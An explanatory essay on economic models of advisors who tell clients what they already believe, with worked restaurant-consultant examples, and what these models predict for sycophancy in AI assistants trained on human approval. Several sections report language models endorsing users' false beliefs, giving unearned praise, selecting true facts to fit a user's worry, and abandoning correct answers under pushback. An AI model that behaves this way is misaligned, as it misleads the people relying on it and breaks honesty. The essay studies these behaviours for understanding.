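# Economic models of advisors who conform to client beliefs, and what they predict for AI assistants

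## Advisors, clients and prior beliefs

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how people with private information report it to others who act on it. Part of that work concerns advisors who tell clients what the clients already believe. An advisor is anyone who holds information and reports on it, such as an employee, a forecaster, a newspaper or an AI assistant. The client receives the report, and the advisor's reward depends on the client's judgement. Economists have proposed several reasons for such conformity. In Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", workers conform because their manager checks their findings against his own opinion. In a model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, a newspaper that contradicts its readers looks badly informed to them. Some clients simply enjoy hearing that they are right. Researchers who study language models have documented similar behaviour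 in AI assistants, which they call sycophancy.

A restaurant owner is wrongly convinced that a second branch would make money. She hires a consultant to survey the neighbourhood, and the results are unfavourable. The consultant has to choose what to tell her, and she will decide next month whether to hire him again, long before a branch could open and show which of them was right.

The owner's prior is the probability she gives to the claim before she hears from the consultant, say 80 percent. The survey is his signal: private evidence, possibly mistaken. Suppose that such surveys are right three times in four, whether the branch would succeed or fail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the owner should hold if he passes the bad result on honestly:

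P(claim | signal) = P(signal | claim) × P(claim) / [P(signal | claim) × P(claim) + P(signal | not claim) × P(not claim)]

= 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Out of 100 such branches, the owner expects 80 to succeed and 20 to fail. The survey would be unfavourable for 20 of the successes and 15 of the failures, so most of the unfavourable results would be false alarms. An owner who reasons correctly and trusts the consultant's honesty will therefore still think after an honest "no" that the branch would probably succeed and that his survey was probably wrong. After a "yes", she would be 92 percent sure that he was right.

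Slant is the gap between what the advisor reports and what his own evidence supports, in the direction of the client's prior. If the consultant began with no opinion either way, he would put the probability at 25 percent after the survey. If he tells the owner 60 percent, the slant is 35 percentage points. If the survey had been favourable, a "yes" would have pleased her just as much but contained no slant, because the evidence would have supported it.

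### Cheap talk and career concerns

The consultant's words cost him nothing, and the owner cannot verify them when he speaks. Economists call a report of this sort cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much it can convey when the two sides want different things. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard example. The right amount to spend on a project, θ, lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and only the advisor knows it. The client wants to spend exactly θ. The advisor wants her to spend θ + b. If she believed every figure he named, he would add b to each of them, so she cannot take exact figures at face value. Only coarse statements remain credible, such as "low" or "high", and the cut-offs between them must satisfy

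θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

When b = 0.1, the advisor can credibly make only two statements, "low" and "high", with the cut-off at 0.3. The client spends 0.15 when she hears "low" and 0.65 when she hears "high". An advisor who knows that the right amount is exactly 0.3 would like her to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to misstate which side of the cut-off the right amount is on. Once b reaches 0.25, the client learns nothing. The advisor can credibly tell her more when their preferences are closer. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands. The client in this model is never fooled on average, but she gets less detail, which leaves both her and the advisor worse off.

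Crawford and Sobel took the advisor's motive as given. In the restaurant case it comes from the next contract, and economists speak of career concerns. The classic model is Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). A manager has a talent η that nobody knows precisely, himself included. His output in each period is

y = η + a + ε

where a is his effort and ε is luck. No contract ties his pay to his output. Employers pay him in advance what they expect him to produce, and they form that expectation from his record. He therefore works harder, in order to look talented. Employers foresee this and subtract the effort they expect, so he deceives nobody. Yet he cannot stop, because they would read a drop in output as a lack of talent. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when employers know least. If talent stays fixed, effort fades towards zero as the record grows. Heinsalu (2018),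 in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics and left the results qualitatively the same.

Clients can judge an advisor's talent from his reports in much the same way. But while the manager's extra effort at least produces something, an advisor who distorts his findings to look competent destroys the information that the client paid for. Even a client who expects the distortion and discounts the report accordingly cannot recover what the advisor left out.

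### Whose wishes the slant follows

Advisors also slant reports for reasons unrelated to the client's beliefs. If the consultant were secretly paid a commission by the landlord of the new premises, he would recommend the branch to optimists and pessimists alike. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a review of economic theories of the press, calls this supply-driven bias. For example, a newspaper owner might give up some profit to get readers to vote a certain way. Demand-driven bias arises even when the owner cares only about audience size, because readers choose outlets that match their views.

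Given the same evidence, a consultant on commission gives every client the same advice, while a consultant who follows his clients adjusts his advice to what each one wants to hear. He will read the same survey as encouraging for an owner who hopes to expand and as discouraging for one who dreads it. He gains from the client's approval and is indifferent to whether the branch ever opens. Theories of conformity concern this second kind of consultant. They are relevant to AI assistants because a company that earns more when people like its product can produce demand-driven slant without having any view on what its users should believe.

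### Training on approval

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text, and then adjust it so that it produces answers people rate highly. The usual name for the main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the procedure in formulas. Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that differences in score reproduce the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form,

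P(rater prefers answer y to answer y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters prefer the answer about 73 percent of the time. In the last step, developers adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(adjusted model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adjusted model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. Including it in the formula keeps the two models close, and a larger β lets them differ more. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the outcome only to the extent that raters prefer true answers to false ones. The raters need not be the people who later use the assistant.

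### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic when it agrees with or validates a user where the evidence calls for correction or qualification. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that suits proofs. They define a model's sycophancy as the average rate at which it endorses a user's false belief, across prompts that convey the belief openly or through a loaded question. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition, under which an answer with no factual errors can be sycophantic if affirming the user has displaced independent judgement. Warmth, politeness and genuine agreement do not count as sycophancy on their own.

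Even on plain matters of fact, sycophancy is hard to identify because the user's opinion may itself be evidence. The restaurant owner knows her trade, and a sensible consultant would give her optimism some weight. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore count as sycophancy only the shift that goes beyond a rational response to what the user has said. They ask a model for its prior, for the likelihood of a piece of evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its final probability, which they compare with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other figures. They also attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party in one prompt and to the user in another. If the model shifts further when the opinion is the user's, the information in the opinion cannot easily explain the difference. The control is imperfect, because a user may know more about her own affairs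 than a stranger does, but it is fairer than counting every change of answer as sycophancy.

Slant can take the form of agreement with a false claim, which is different from flattery. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), agreement adopts the user's position, while praise evaluates the position or the person who holds it, and a model can do either without the other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong. The model flatters her by contradicting that belief and assuring her that she did not.

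Selective use of true facts is harder to detect. Gentzkow and colleagues illustrate it with three reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News led by reporting that at least 54 Iraqis were killed and eight captured. The New York Times put the number killed at "as many as 54" and mentioned Iraqi anger. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the hospital were civilians'. Someone who read only one of these reports could get a skewed picture without reading a false sentence.

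*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that chooses facts to fit the user's beliefs. In each round the chatbot draws two true facts about, for instance, the safety of vaccines, and may mention one. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random, so a worried user hears an alarming fact 40 percent of the time even though the vaccines are safe. A "factual sycophant" picks whichever fact better fits the worry the user has just voiced, so the user hears an alarming fact whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens with probability 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent. Most of the facts the worried user hears are then misleading, even though all of them are true. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found the same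 tendency in an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning.

Measuring slant of this kind requires a benchmark. For an outright misstatement, the benchmark is the truthful report. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that selection has no such natural benchmark, because every account leaves out most facts. Chandra and colleagues assume that the benchmark is their random draw. Outside a model, someone has to decide what a balanced selection would look like.

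Researchers disagree on how much of this the term "sycophancy" should cover. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviour by whether it was directed at the user's position or at the user as a person, and by whether it was explicit or implicit. The table gives the number of papers that dealt with each type; some dealt with several.

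| Object of the behaviour | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable claims | 44 (endorses an error) | 11 (leaves a false premise uncorrected) |
| Opinions and values | 30 (adopts the user's view) | 16 (selects or frames evidence to favour it) |
| Abilities and character | 12 (unearned praise) | 1 (lowers its standards) |
| Feelings | 11 (endorses them regardless) | 5 (avoids unwelcome feedback) |

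Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3, highly non-sycophantic, to +3, highly sycophantic. Of these researchers, 94 percent considered sycophancy a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less on what it was. The average ratings formed a stable ranking, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1, but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18. Abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back had the highest average rating, 2.13. Selectively presenting information that supports the user's opinion scored 1.75 and unwarranted praise 1.74, whereas leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39. Experts recognised deference to a user's position whether it was open or indirect, but recognised deference to the person mainly when it was open.

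They rated a model that moves from a wrong answer to a right one under pressure only 0.14 points to the non-sycophantic side of neutral. Their doubt has some basis, because a model that yields to pressure alone will yield whether users are right or wrong, and a correct final answer is little evidence of how the model reached it.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a related distinction between "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgement shifts, and "social" sycophancy, where it may not. People broadly agree that substantive sycophancy is undesirable, but whether social sycophancy is undesirable depends on context. A grieving user, for example, may need reassurance more than critique.

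The choice of definition can reverse a result. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models give up factual answers when users object, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which tests validation and framing in personal advice, ranked Gemini the least sycophantic. The economic models apply mostly to the top half of the table, since they require a claim, evidence about it and a client with a prior. They cover praise for the user's character only when clients have a taste for confirmation.

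## Advice graded against the client's own opinion

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models an advisor who conforms even though the client doesn't want to be flattered. The client is a supervisor who wants an employee to find something out, which takes effort. The firm has no objective measure of his work, so she has to judge it herself, which economists call subjective performance evaluation. Her attempt to reward his effort gives him a reason to agree with her.

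The economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A supervisor needs to know some number X. Her employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the closer his finding tends to be to X. She has her own estimate, which is less accurate than his could be. Nobody will ever learn anything more about X than these two figures, so she can only reward him for how close his figure comes to hers. This still gives him a reason to be careful, because both figures scatter around the truth and a careful employee will land near her estimate more often than a careless one.

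The problem arises when the advisor can also find out something about the client's own estimate. He may have overheard a remark, or noticed which reports she liked last year. He will then move his report closer to her estimate, which raises his pay but makes the report less accurate.

### A worked example

Suppose that the restaurant owner gives the job to an employee instead of a consultant and asks him how many customers a second branch would draw each week. Call the true number X. Before anyone looks into it, no figure is likelier than any other (a flat prior). Three pieces of information then exist, measured in hundreds of customers:

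- The employee's finding, S, equals X plus an error with variance 1, so it is typically off by about 100 customers.
- The owner's estimate, B, equals X plus an error with variance 4, so it is typically off by about 200.
- The employee's hint, H, equals B plus an error with variance 1. It tells him roughly what the owner thinks.

The errors are independent of one another and average zero. The owner pays the employee a fixed sum minus k(R − B)², where R is the figure he reports and k is a positive number she chooses.

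An honest employee would report his best estimate of X. The hint deserves some weight in it, because the owner's opinion is itself evidence. To combine independent estimates, he should weight each by one divided by its variance. As evidence about X, the hint contains the owner's error as well as its own, so its variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The weights are then

weight on the hint = (1/5) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 1/6

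weight on the finding = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 5/6

An employee who wants the highest pay has a different target. On average, the squared gap between R and B equals the square of the distance from R to his best prediction of B, plus an amount that he cannot influence. He should therefore report his best prediction of B. The hint misses B only by its own error, with variance 1. His finding misses it by his error and the owner's together, with variance 1 + 4 = 5. The weights are now

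weight on the hint = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 5/6

weight on the finding = (1/5) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 1/6

If his survey points to 1,000 customers and the hint to 1,300, his honest answer is 1,050. He maximises his expected pay by answering 1,250, so the slant is 200 customers. The table gives the average squared gaps, in the same units as the variances, for several ways of weighting the hint.

| Weight on the hint | Gap between report and truth | Gap between report and owner's estimate |
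|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1/6 (honest) | 0.83 | 3.50 |
| 1/2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5/6 (highest pay) | 3.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

An owner who knows exactly what the employee is doing can subtract her own opinion from his report. But she does not know how far off his hint was, and scaling up the small part of the report that came from his survey also scales up that error. If she combines the result with her own estimate, the variance of her error falls from 4 to about 3.5. An honest report would have reduced it to about 0.8.

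The same steps work for any variances. Write s for the variance of the employee's error, b for the owner's and h for the hint's:

honest weight on the hint = s / (s + b + h)

pay-maximising weight on the hint = (s + b) / (s + b + h)

excess weight = b / (s + b + h)

If the employee has no hint, h is infinite and both weights are zero. He reports his own finding, which is also his best estimate of the truth, and the owner's scheme works as intended. If the hint is exact, h is zero and the pay-maximising weight is 1. He repeats the owner's opinion and ignores his survey, although an honest employee would give her opinion a weight of only 1/5.

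The excess weight grows with b, so the distortion is worst when the owner knows least. A poor opinion is weak evidence about customers, but a hint about it predicts the owner's grading just as well as a hint about a good one. The distortion remains even if the employee is an expert. If he learned the exact truth from his survey (s = 0), the owner's opinion would be useless to him as evidence, but he would still put a weight of 4/5 on the hint.

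### Effort against honesty

The hint also changes where the employee puts his effort. Without it, the average squared gap that determines his pay is s + b, so each unit of variance he removes from his own error reduces the gap by a full unit. With it, the gap is h(s + b) / (s + b + h). At the values in the example, a small cut in the survey's variance reduces the gap by only 1/36 of that cut, whereas a small cut in the hint's variance reduces it by 25/36. An hour spent making the hint slightly more precise is therefore worth 25 times as much to him as an hour that removes the same amount of variance from the survey. Overcoming Bias similarly says that employees may profit richly from studying the boss, but that their study is a waste to a boss who wants a good estimate of X.

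The owner can drop the bonus. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best without incentive pay, because its workers then stay honest. An employee on a flat wage gains nothing by slanting his report, but he also gains nothing by working hard at the survey, so the firm has to weigh carelessness against conformity. In the example, flat pay is much better, provided the employee still does some work out of pride or habit. The conforming employee's report misses the truth by 3.5 on average, and the variance of an honest employee's error could rise from 1 to nearly 12 before his report, taken at face value, was as bad. If the employee did no work without a bonus, the owner would have only her own estimate, and even the conforming employee's report would be slightly better than no report.

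In the example as it stands, the size of the bonus makes no difference to the slant, because any positive k leads to the same weights. A person who dislikes misreporting would behave less mechanically. Suppose that moving away from his honest estimate costs him c times the square of the distance. He will then report

R = (k × best prediction of B + c × honest estimate) / (k + c)

When k equals c, he puts a weight of 1/2 on the hint. A bigger bonus now increases both his effort and his conformity, and the owner has to choose how much of each she wants.

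Prendergast predicted that firms will centralise decisions more than they would if workers had no desire to conform. The example suggests one reason. An honest report would remove about four fifths of the variance in the owner's error, but a conforming one removes about an eighth. If reports take time and money, she may as well decide on her own. That would be a sensible response to employees who have little to add once they have guessed what she thinks, though an observer might take it for arrogance.

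Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion about pay from a different starting point. In their account, subjective evaluation lets supervisors act on personal preferences among their staff. Firms respond by making pay less sensitive to performance and by allocating rewards through bureaucratic procedures, even though they know these procedures will sometimes reward the wrong person. Prendergast and Topel argue that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly, though seemingly simpler, creates other problems, including more yes men.

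Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that firms face this choice. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both full effort and truthful reports from the worker. On their account, the trade-off comes from the kind of contract Prendergast considered and is not a general feature of employment.

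The worked example suggests why better contracts might exist. The owner could ask the employee for two figures, his finding and what he believes her opinion to be. She could then calculate the best prediction of B from the two and pay him according to how close it comes. He would have no reason to distort either figure, since the formula already adjusts his finding towards her opinion, and she could read his finding separately. But the scheme is fragile, because many false pairs of figures give the same prediction as the true pair, and he would lose nothing by reporting one of them. It also still rewards him for finding out what she thinks, and it requires him to tell his boss openly that he has been guessing at her opinion. Few firms use such contracts, while the simpler rule of rewarding people whose judgement seems sound is common.

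### The premises

The result depends on three conditions. The first is that no evidence of the truth arrives before the owner sets the employee's pay. Suppose instead that, with probability q, the branch opens before she settles the bonus, and she then compares his report with the actual number of customers. The weight on the hint that maximises his pay becomes 5/6 − (2/3)q, which falls as q rises and reaches the honest weight of 1/6 when feedback is certain.

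The employee must also know something of the owner's opinion, and this part of the model fits real workplaces poorly. Hanson observes that a boss who revealed her estimate before the employee began work could not motivate him. In the formula, a better survey adds nothing to his pay when h is zero. Such a boss should therefore hide her opinion until the last possible moment. If she has several employees, she can also reward them for agreeing with one another, but she should then prevent them from conferring, or they will conform to the common opinion instead of hers. Yet the bosses of real yes men usually make their views plain and encourage their staff to talk to one another.

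Hanson offers two explanations for this. A boss may want to show dominance, or she may have a boss of her own who judges her by whether her subordinates agree with her, in which case she wants them to know what to say. He adds that she will want to appear to welcome dissent. Hanson offers no test of either explanation. If the second is right, the boss herself benefits from agreement, and she is no longer the truth-seeking client of the original model.

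The last condition is that pay depends on agreement. An employee on a flat wage has no reason to conform, and neither does one who is paid for something else, like the consultant on the landlord's commission. The employee's reputation is irrelevant here because the owner is paying for one report and is not trying to find out how able the employee is.

### Financial advisors

People who seek investment advice meet the first two conditions fairly well. Years may pass before they can tell good advice from bad, and even then luck obscures the difference. The portfolio they bring gives the advisor a good idea of what they believe. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) used this in *The Market for Financial Advice*, an audit study in which trained people posed as ordinary clients and recorded how financial advisors treated them. These auditors presented different portfolios, each chosen to reflect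 a particular belief or mistake.

Some auditors brought a returns-chasing portfolio, built by buying whatever had recently gone up. This mistake suits advisors, who can earn money when clients trade. Other auditors brought portfolios that ran against the advisors' financial interests. One of these held a large amount of company stock, and another consisted of index funds, which track the whole market and charge very low fees. A client with index funds is well diversified, so an advisor acting only in the client's interest would have little reason to change them.

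The advisors failed to correct their clients' mistakes, and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the advisors. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, which have higher fees, even when the client arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

Advisors who encouraged returns-chasing may have wanted the client's approval, as yes men do, or the fees that her strategy generates. The index-fund portfolio separates the two motives because agreeing with that client costs the advisor money. An advisor who wanted only her approval would have told her that she was doing well. The advisors instead tried to move her into more expensive funds, which is evidence that fees mattered more to them than agreement did.

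Conformity may still have played a part. An advisor can want both approval and fees, and might have pressed the index-fund client harder if she had seemed undecided. Some advisors may also sincerely believe that active managers beat the market, in which case their advice was mistaken but not slanted in the sense used here. To isolate conformity, a researcher would have to find advisors who earn the same whatever the client buys, and then vary only the client's opinion.

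### An experiment with managers and workers

In a laboratory, researchers can remove commissions and control who knows whose opinion. Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012) did this in *Ingratiation and Favoritism* with 500 students in Lyon, 125 of whom played managers and 375 workers. All of them first gave their opinions, on a scale from 1 to 100, of a naïve painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants, and said how much each opinion mattered to them.

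The students then played in groups of one manager and three workers, and the computer formed new groups after every round. At the start of each round, the workers learned the manager's opinion on one of the four topics. They then answered two general-knowledge questions and saw their own scores. The manager, who earned a fixed 12 points, could look at the workers' scores and opinions before giving 10 points to one of them and 5 to each of the others.

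The experiment had three conditions. In the first, workers' original opinions stood. In the second, workers could revise their opinions before the manager saw them, and the manager knew this. The third also allowed revision, but a lottery decided who got the 10 points, so workers could not earn them by agreeing with the manager. The table compares the second and third conditions for cases in which the worker and manager initially disagreed.

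| What workers did | Manager decides pay | Lottery decides pay |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the manager's opinion | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Kept their opinion | 37.2% | 60.0% |
| Moved away from it | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Matched the manager's opinion exactly | 11.2% | 4.6% |

The difference of 25 percentage points in the top row is the best measure of conformity for gain. Adjusting for topic, score and other factors raises it to 28 points. But nearly a third of the workers' opinions moved towards the manager's even when a lottery set the pay. Robin and colleagues interpret this as a taste for conformity. The workers may also have been persuaded a little, or have thought that the experimenters expected them to move. Without the lottery condition, this movement would have looked strategic too.

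Workers who cared more about an opinion were less likely to give it up, and there were few exact matches with the manager's opinion. Both findings fit the version of the worked example in which the advisor dislikes misreporting. The workers knew the manager's exact opinion and could copy it without penalty, so a worker who cared only about money would have had little reason not to agree completely.

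The workers were right to expect a reward for agreeing with the manager. When opinions could not change, being closest to the manager's opinion raised a worker's chance of getting the 10 points by 22 percentage points, and having the best score raised it by 32. When managers knew that workers could revise their opinions, and so had reason to distrust agreement, the effect of agreement fell to 10 percentage points. Of the 71 managers whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 20 rewarded only the best score, 22 rewarded both score and agreement, 10 rewarded only agreement and 15 rewarded neither. The remaining four penalised good scores or agreement.

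This is good evidence that people shift what they say towards the opinion of someone who sets their pay. It is weaker evidence for Prendergast's mechanism, in which a supervisor rewards agreement because it is her only clue to whether the employee did his work. The managers in Lyon could see the scores, and a worker's view of reggae revealed nothing useful about his general knowledge. Managers who rewarded agreement were indulging a preference, as supervisors do in Prendergast and Topel's model. The workers also had no private evidence about any fact, so the experiment could not measure how much information is lost when people conform.

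The researchers also tried three ways of reducing conformity. The first gave all three workers in a group the same four questions, so that scores reflected ability better, and the second tied the manager's pay to the workers' scores. Both led managers to give more weight to performance, but workers conformed as much as before. Workers never learned how the others had scored or what opinions the others had given, which made it hard to notice that agreement now counted for less. The third change charged workers one point for revising an opinion. This nearly eliminated conformity when a lottery decided who got the larger payment and agreeing brought no reward, raising the share who kept their opinion from 60 to 95 percent. When a manager decided, the share rose from 37 to 64 percent.

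## Why a contrary report looks incompetent

The restaurant owner in the last section caused the conformity herself by paying for agreement. Suppose she now pays a flat fee and wants only accurate advice. She will hire a consultant again if she thinks he is good at his job. His reputation for ability is how likely she thinks it is that he is well informed, and each report can change it.

Incompetent consultants make more mistakes. If the branch would probably succeed, most mistaken surveys will point to failure, so a prediction of failure is more likely than a prediction of success to come from an incompetent consultant. The owner therefore has good reason to think less of a consultant who contradicts her. He can anticipate this and may tell her what she already believes, although she would be better off with the truth.

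### Managers who copy each other

An early version of this argument appears in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), which showed that managers may copy other managers' decisions and ignore their own information. Copying wastes that information but protects their reputations in the labour market. In the model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each has a good or bad signal about whether the investment will be profitable. Smart managers get informative signals and dumb managers get noise, but neither manager knows which type he is. Employers see both decisions and the eventual result, then revise their opinions of the managers.

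Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required a further assumption, that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Under this assumption, a manager who disagrees with his predecessor gives employers a reason to suspect that both are dumb. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers will copy each other without this assumption, except in a special case.

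Suppose everyone gives the investment a 60 percent chance of success and an average manager's signal is right three times in four. The first manager gets a good signal and invests, which raises everyone's estimate to 82 percent. The second gets a bad signal, which brings his own estimate back down to 60. Success is still more likely than failure, so he invests too, because that gives him the better chance of looking right. If a failure costs twice what a success earns, the investment loses money on average at those odds, and his shareholders would have wanted him to refuse. Like the restaurant consultant, he faces an audience that already leans one way when he decides.

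### Why full honesty fails

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, put the problem in a general form. An expert receives a signal whose accuracy depends on his ability, and he sends a report. In their main model he does not know his own ability. The client later learns the truth for certain, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of him by Bayes' rule. The expert chooses the report m that maximises

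expected reputation = sum over possible truths x of P(x | his signal) × reputation(m, x)

where reputation(m, x) is what she will think of him if he reports m and the truth turns out to be x.

A consultant can gain by misreporting his survey even though the client always learns the actual outcome. Suppose the owner expects a second branch to draw 1,000 customers a week and the consultant's survey points to 1,400. If her expectation and his survey are equally reliable, his best estimate is 1,200. Able consultants produce surveys that land near the truth, so she will judge him by how close his reported figure is to the actual number. If she takes his word for what the survey found, he does best to claim that it found 1,200.

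She could ask for his best estimate instead. The honest answer would be 1,200, and she would infer from it that the survey had pointed to 1,400. To make her think that it pointed to 1,200, he has to answer 1,100. If she learns to correct for this, he has a reason to lower his answer further. She cannot recover exactly what he found in any stable arrangement.

Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that this failure is the normal case. If the signal reveals anything about ability, full honesty is possible only for exceptional combinations of the client's prior and the value the expert places on reputation, and a slight change in either rules it out. They give two exceptions. An expert will be honest if the client has no prior opinion, since he has nothing to shade his report towards. He will also be honest if his signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because any figure other than the one he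 saw has no chance of being exactly right.

The expert can still convey some information. When the client's uncertainty follows a bell curve, he can credibly tell her whether his signal lies above or below what she expected. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, conclude that an expert can convey the direction of his information but not its intensity. This resembles the "low" and "high" reports in Crawford and Sobel's model, although the expert here wants only to look able, not to make the client spend too much. Again, a fully rational client is not fooled on average but gets less information, and later employers also learn less about the expert's ability. The expert gains nothing on average either, if he values each increase in reputation equally. If clients take reports more literally than the theory assumes, his shading will also mislead them.

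With a yes-or-no question, an honest equilibrium exists when the client's prior is no stronger than the average advisor's accuracy. The consultant in the first section does not meet this condition, because his surveys were right 75 percent of the time and the owner was 80 percent sure of success. Even after an unfavourable survey, he thinks success is more likely than failure. He will therefore predict success whatever the survey shows, even if the outcome is certain to become known, and the owner will learn nothing from him.

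### One source and its audience

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies the idea to a newspaper whose readers may or may not learn the truth later. The newspaper knows whether its own quality is high or normal. Readers care only about accuracy, because they benefit from choosing an action that fits the facts. A high-quality newspaper always knows the truth and is assumed to report it. A normal one has an informative but imperfect signal of the truth and can print what it likes. The more likely readers think it is to be high quality, the higher its future profits.

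The restaurant owner can stand in for the readers. Half of all consultants are strong, and their surveys are always right. The other half are weak, and their surveys are right 90 percent of the time. Each consultant knows which type he is. The owner and the consultant both start out believing that the branch would have an 80 percent chance of success.

Strong consultants predict success 80 percent of the time. Weak ones, if they are honest, do so with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. An owner who takes both at their word will revise her opinion as follows:

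P(strong | "succeed") = 0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.74) ≈ 0.52

P(strong | "fail") = 0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.26) ≈ 0.43

If a weak consultant's survey is unfavourable, the probability that the branch would fail is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69, so he should believe the survey. Yet reporting it honestly lowers his reputation from 0.50 to 0.43, while falsely reporting a favourable survey raises it to 0.52.

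He will not always lie. If weak consultants never predicted failure, such a prediction would prove that its author was strong, and every weak consultant would want to make one. The balance comes when the two reports do equally well, which requires weak consultants to predict success exactly as often as strong ones do, 80 percent of the time. They reach that figure by misreporting a share σ of their unfavourable surveys:

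0.74 + 0.26σ = 0.80, so σ ≈ 0.23

Both reports then leave reputation at 0.50, and the owner learns nothing about the consultant she hired. This equation does not include the share of strong consultants, so even a small chance of hiring one produces the slant.

The slant harms the owner mainly when she is wrong. If all consultants were honest and she followed their advice, she would open 5 percent of the branches that would fail and reject 5 percent of those that would succeed. With the slant, she opens 15 percent of the branches that would fail and rejects about 4 percent of those that would succeed. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed that when strong sources are rare, enforced honesty would leave clients no worse off and the sources better off, because better reports are more valuable. But a weak consultant cannot benefit from promising honesty in advance, because once he has an unfavourable survey,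 he gains by misreporting it.

### When the truth comes out later

Later feedback is evidence about the truth that the client receives after the report, independently of the advisor. Suppose the owner learns the truth with probability μ before she decides whether to rehire the consultant, perhaps because a similar restaurant opens next door. These are the reputations she would assign if she still expected the consultant to report honestly.

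| What the owner knows | After "succeed" | After "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| The report only | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| The report was right | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The report was wrong | 0 | 0 |

A wrong report destroys a consultant's reputation because strong consultants are never wrong. A weak consultant with an unfavourable survey has a 69 percent chance of being right if he predicts failure and a 31 percent chance if he predicts success. If he values reputation in proportion to its probability, then

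gain from saying "succeed" = (1 − μ) × (0.519 − 0.435) − μ × (0.692 − 0.308) × 0.526

≈ 0.085 − 0.287μ

The gain from misreporting disappears when μ, the probability that the truth emerges, reaches about 0.295, and honest reporting is then the better choice. Below that level, weak consultants misreport some of their unfavourable surveys.

| Chance that the truth emerges | Share of unfavourable surveys misreported |
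|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 30% or more | 0% |

The threshold depends heavily on how sure the owner is. If she and the consultant both begin at 60 percent, a 5 percent chance of feedback is enough to keep him honest, but if they begin at 85 percent, it takes 49 percent. As the prior approaches 90 percent, the accuracy of a weak consultant's survey, the chance of feedback needed approaches 100 percent, because his own evidence is barely enough to change his mind. A consultant who began with no opinion would trust his survey more, so with the owner at 80 percent, he would need only a 17 percent chance of feedback.

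Feedback can remove the slant completely here because the consultant has only two possible findings and two possible reports. In the example with 1,400 customers, he shaded his figure even though the truth always emerged. Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute full honesty in yes-or-no models to the restriction to two reports, which forces a consultant to choose between the truth and its opposite. On a continuous scale, he can always shade his figure a little.

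Another difficulty is that the model treats slant as misreporting, while Gentzkow and colleagues note that selection and summary clearly play a large role in real media bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro defend the model by arguing that readers respond to the impression a report conveys, however the newspaper creates it. This is reasonable for the reader's first judgement but less convincing for later feedback, because when a newspaper has only left out an awkward fact, events can't prove what it printed false. Feedback will discipline the newspaper only if readers remember the impression its report gave as well as the words.

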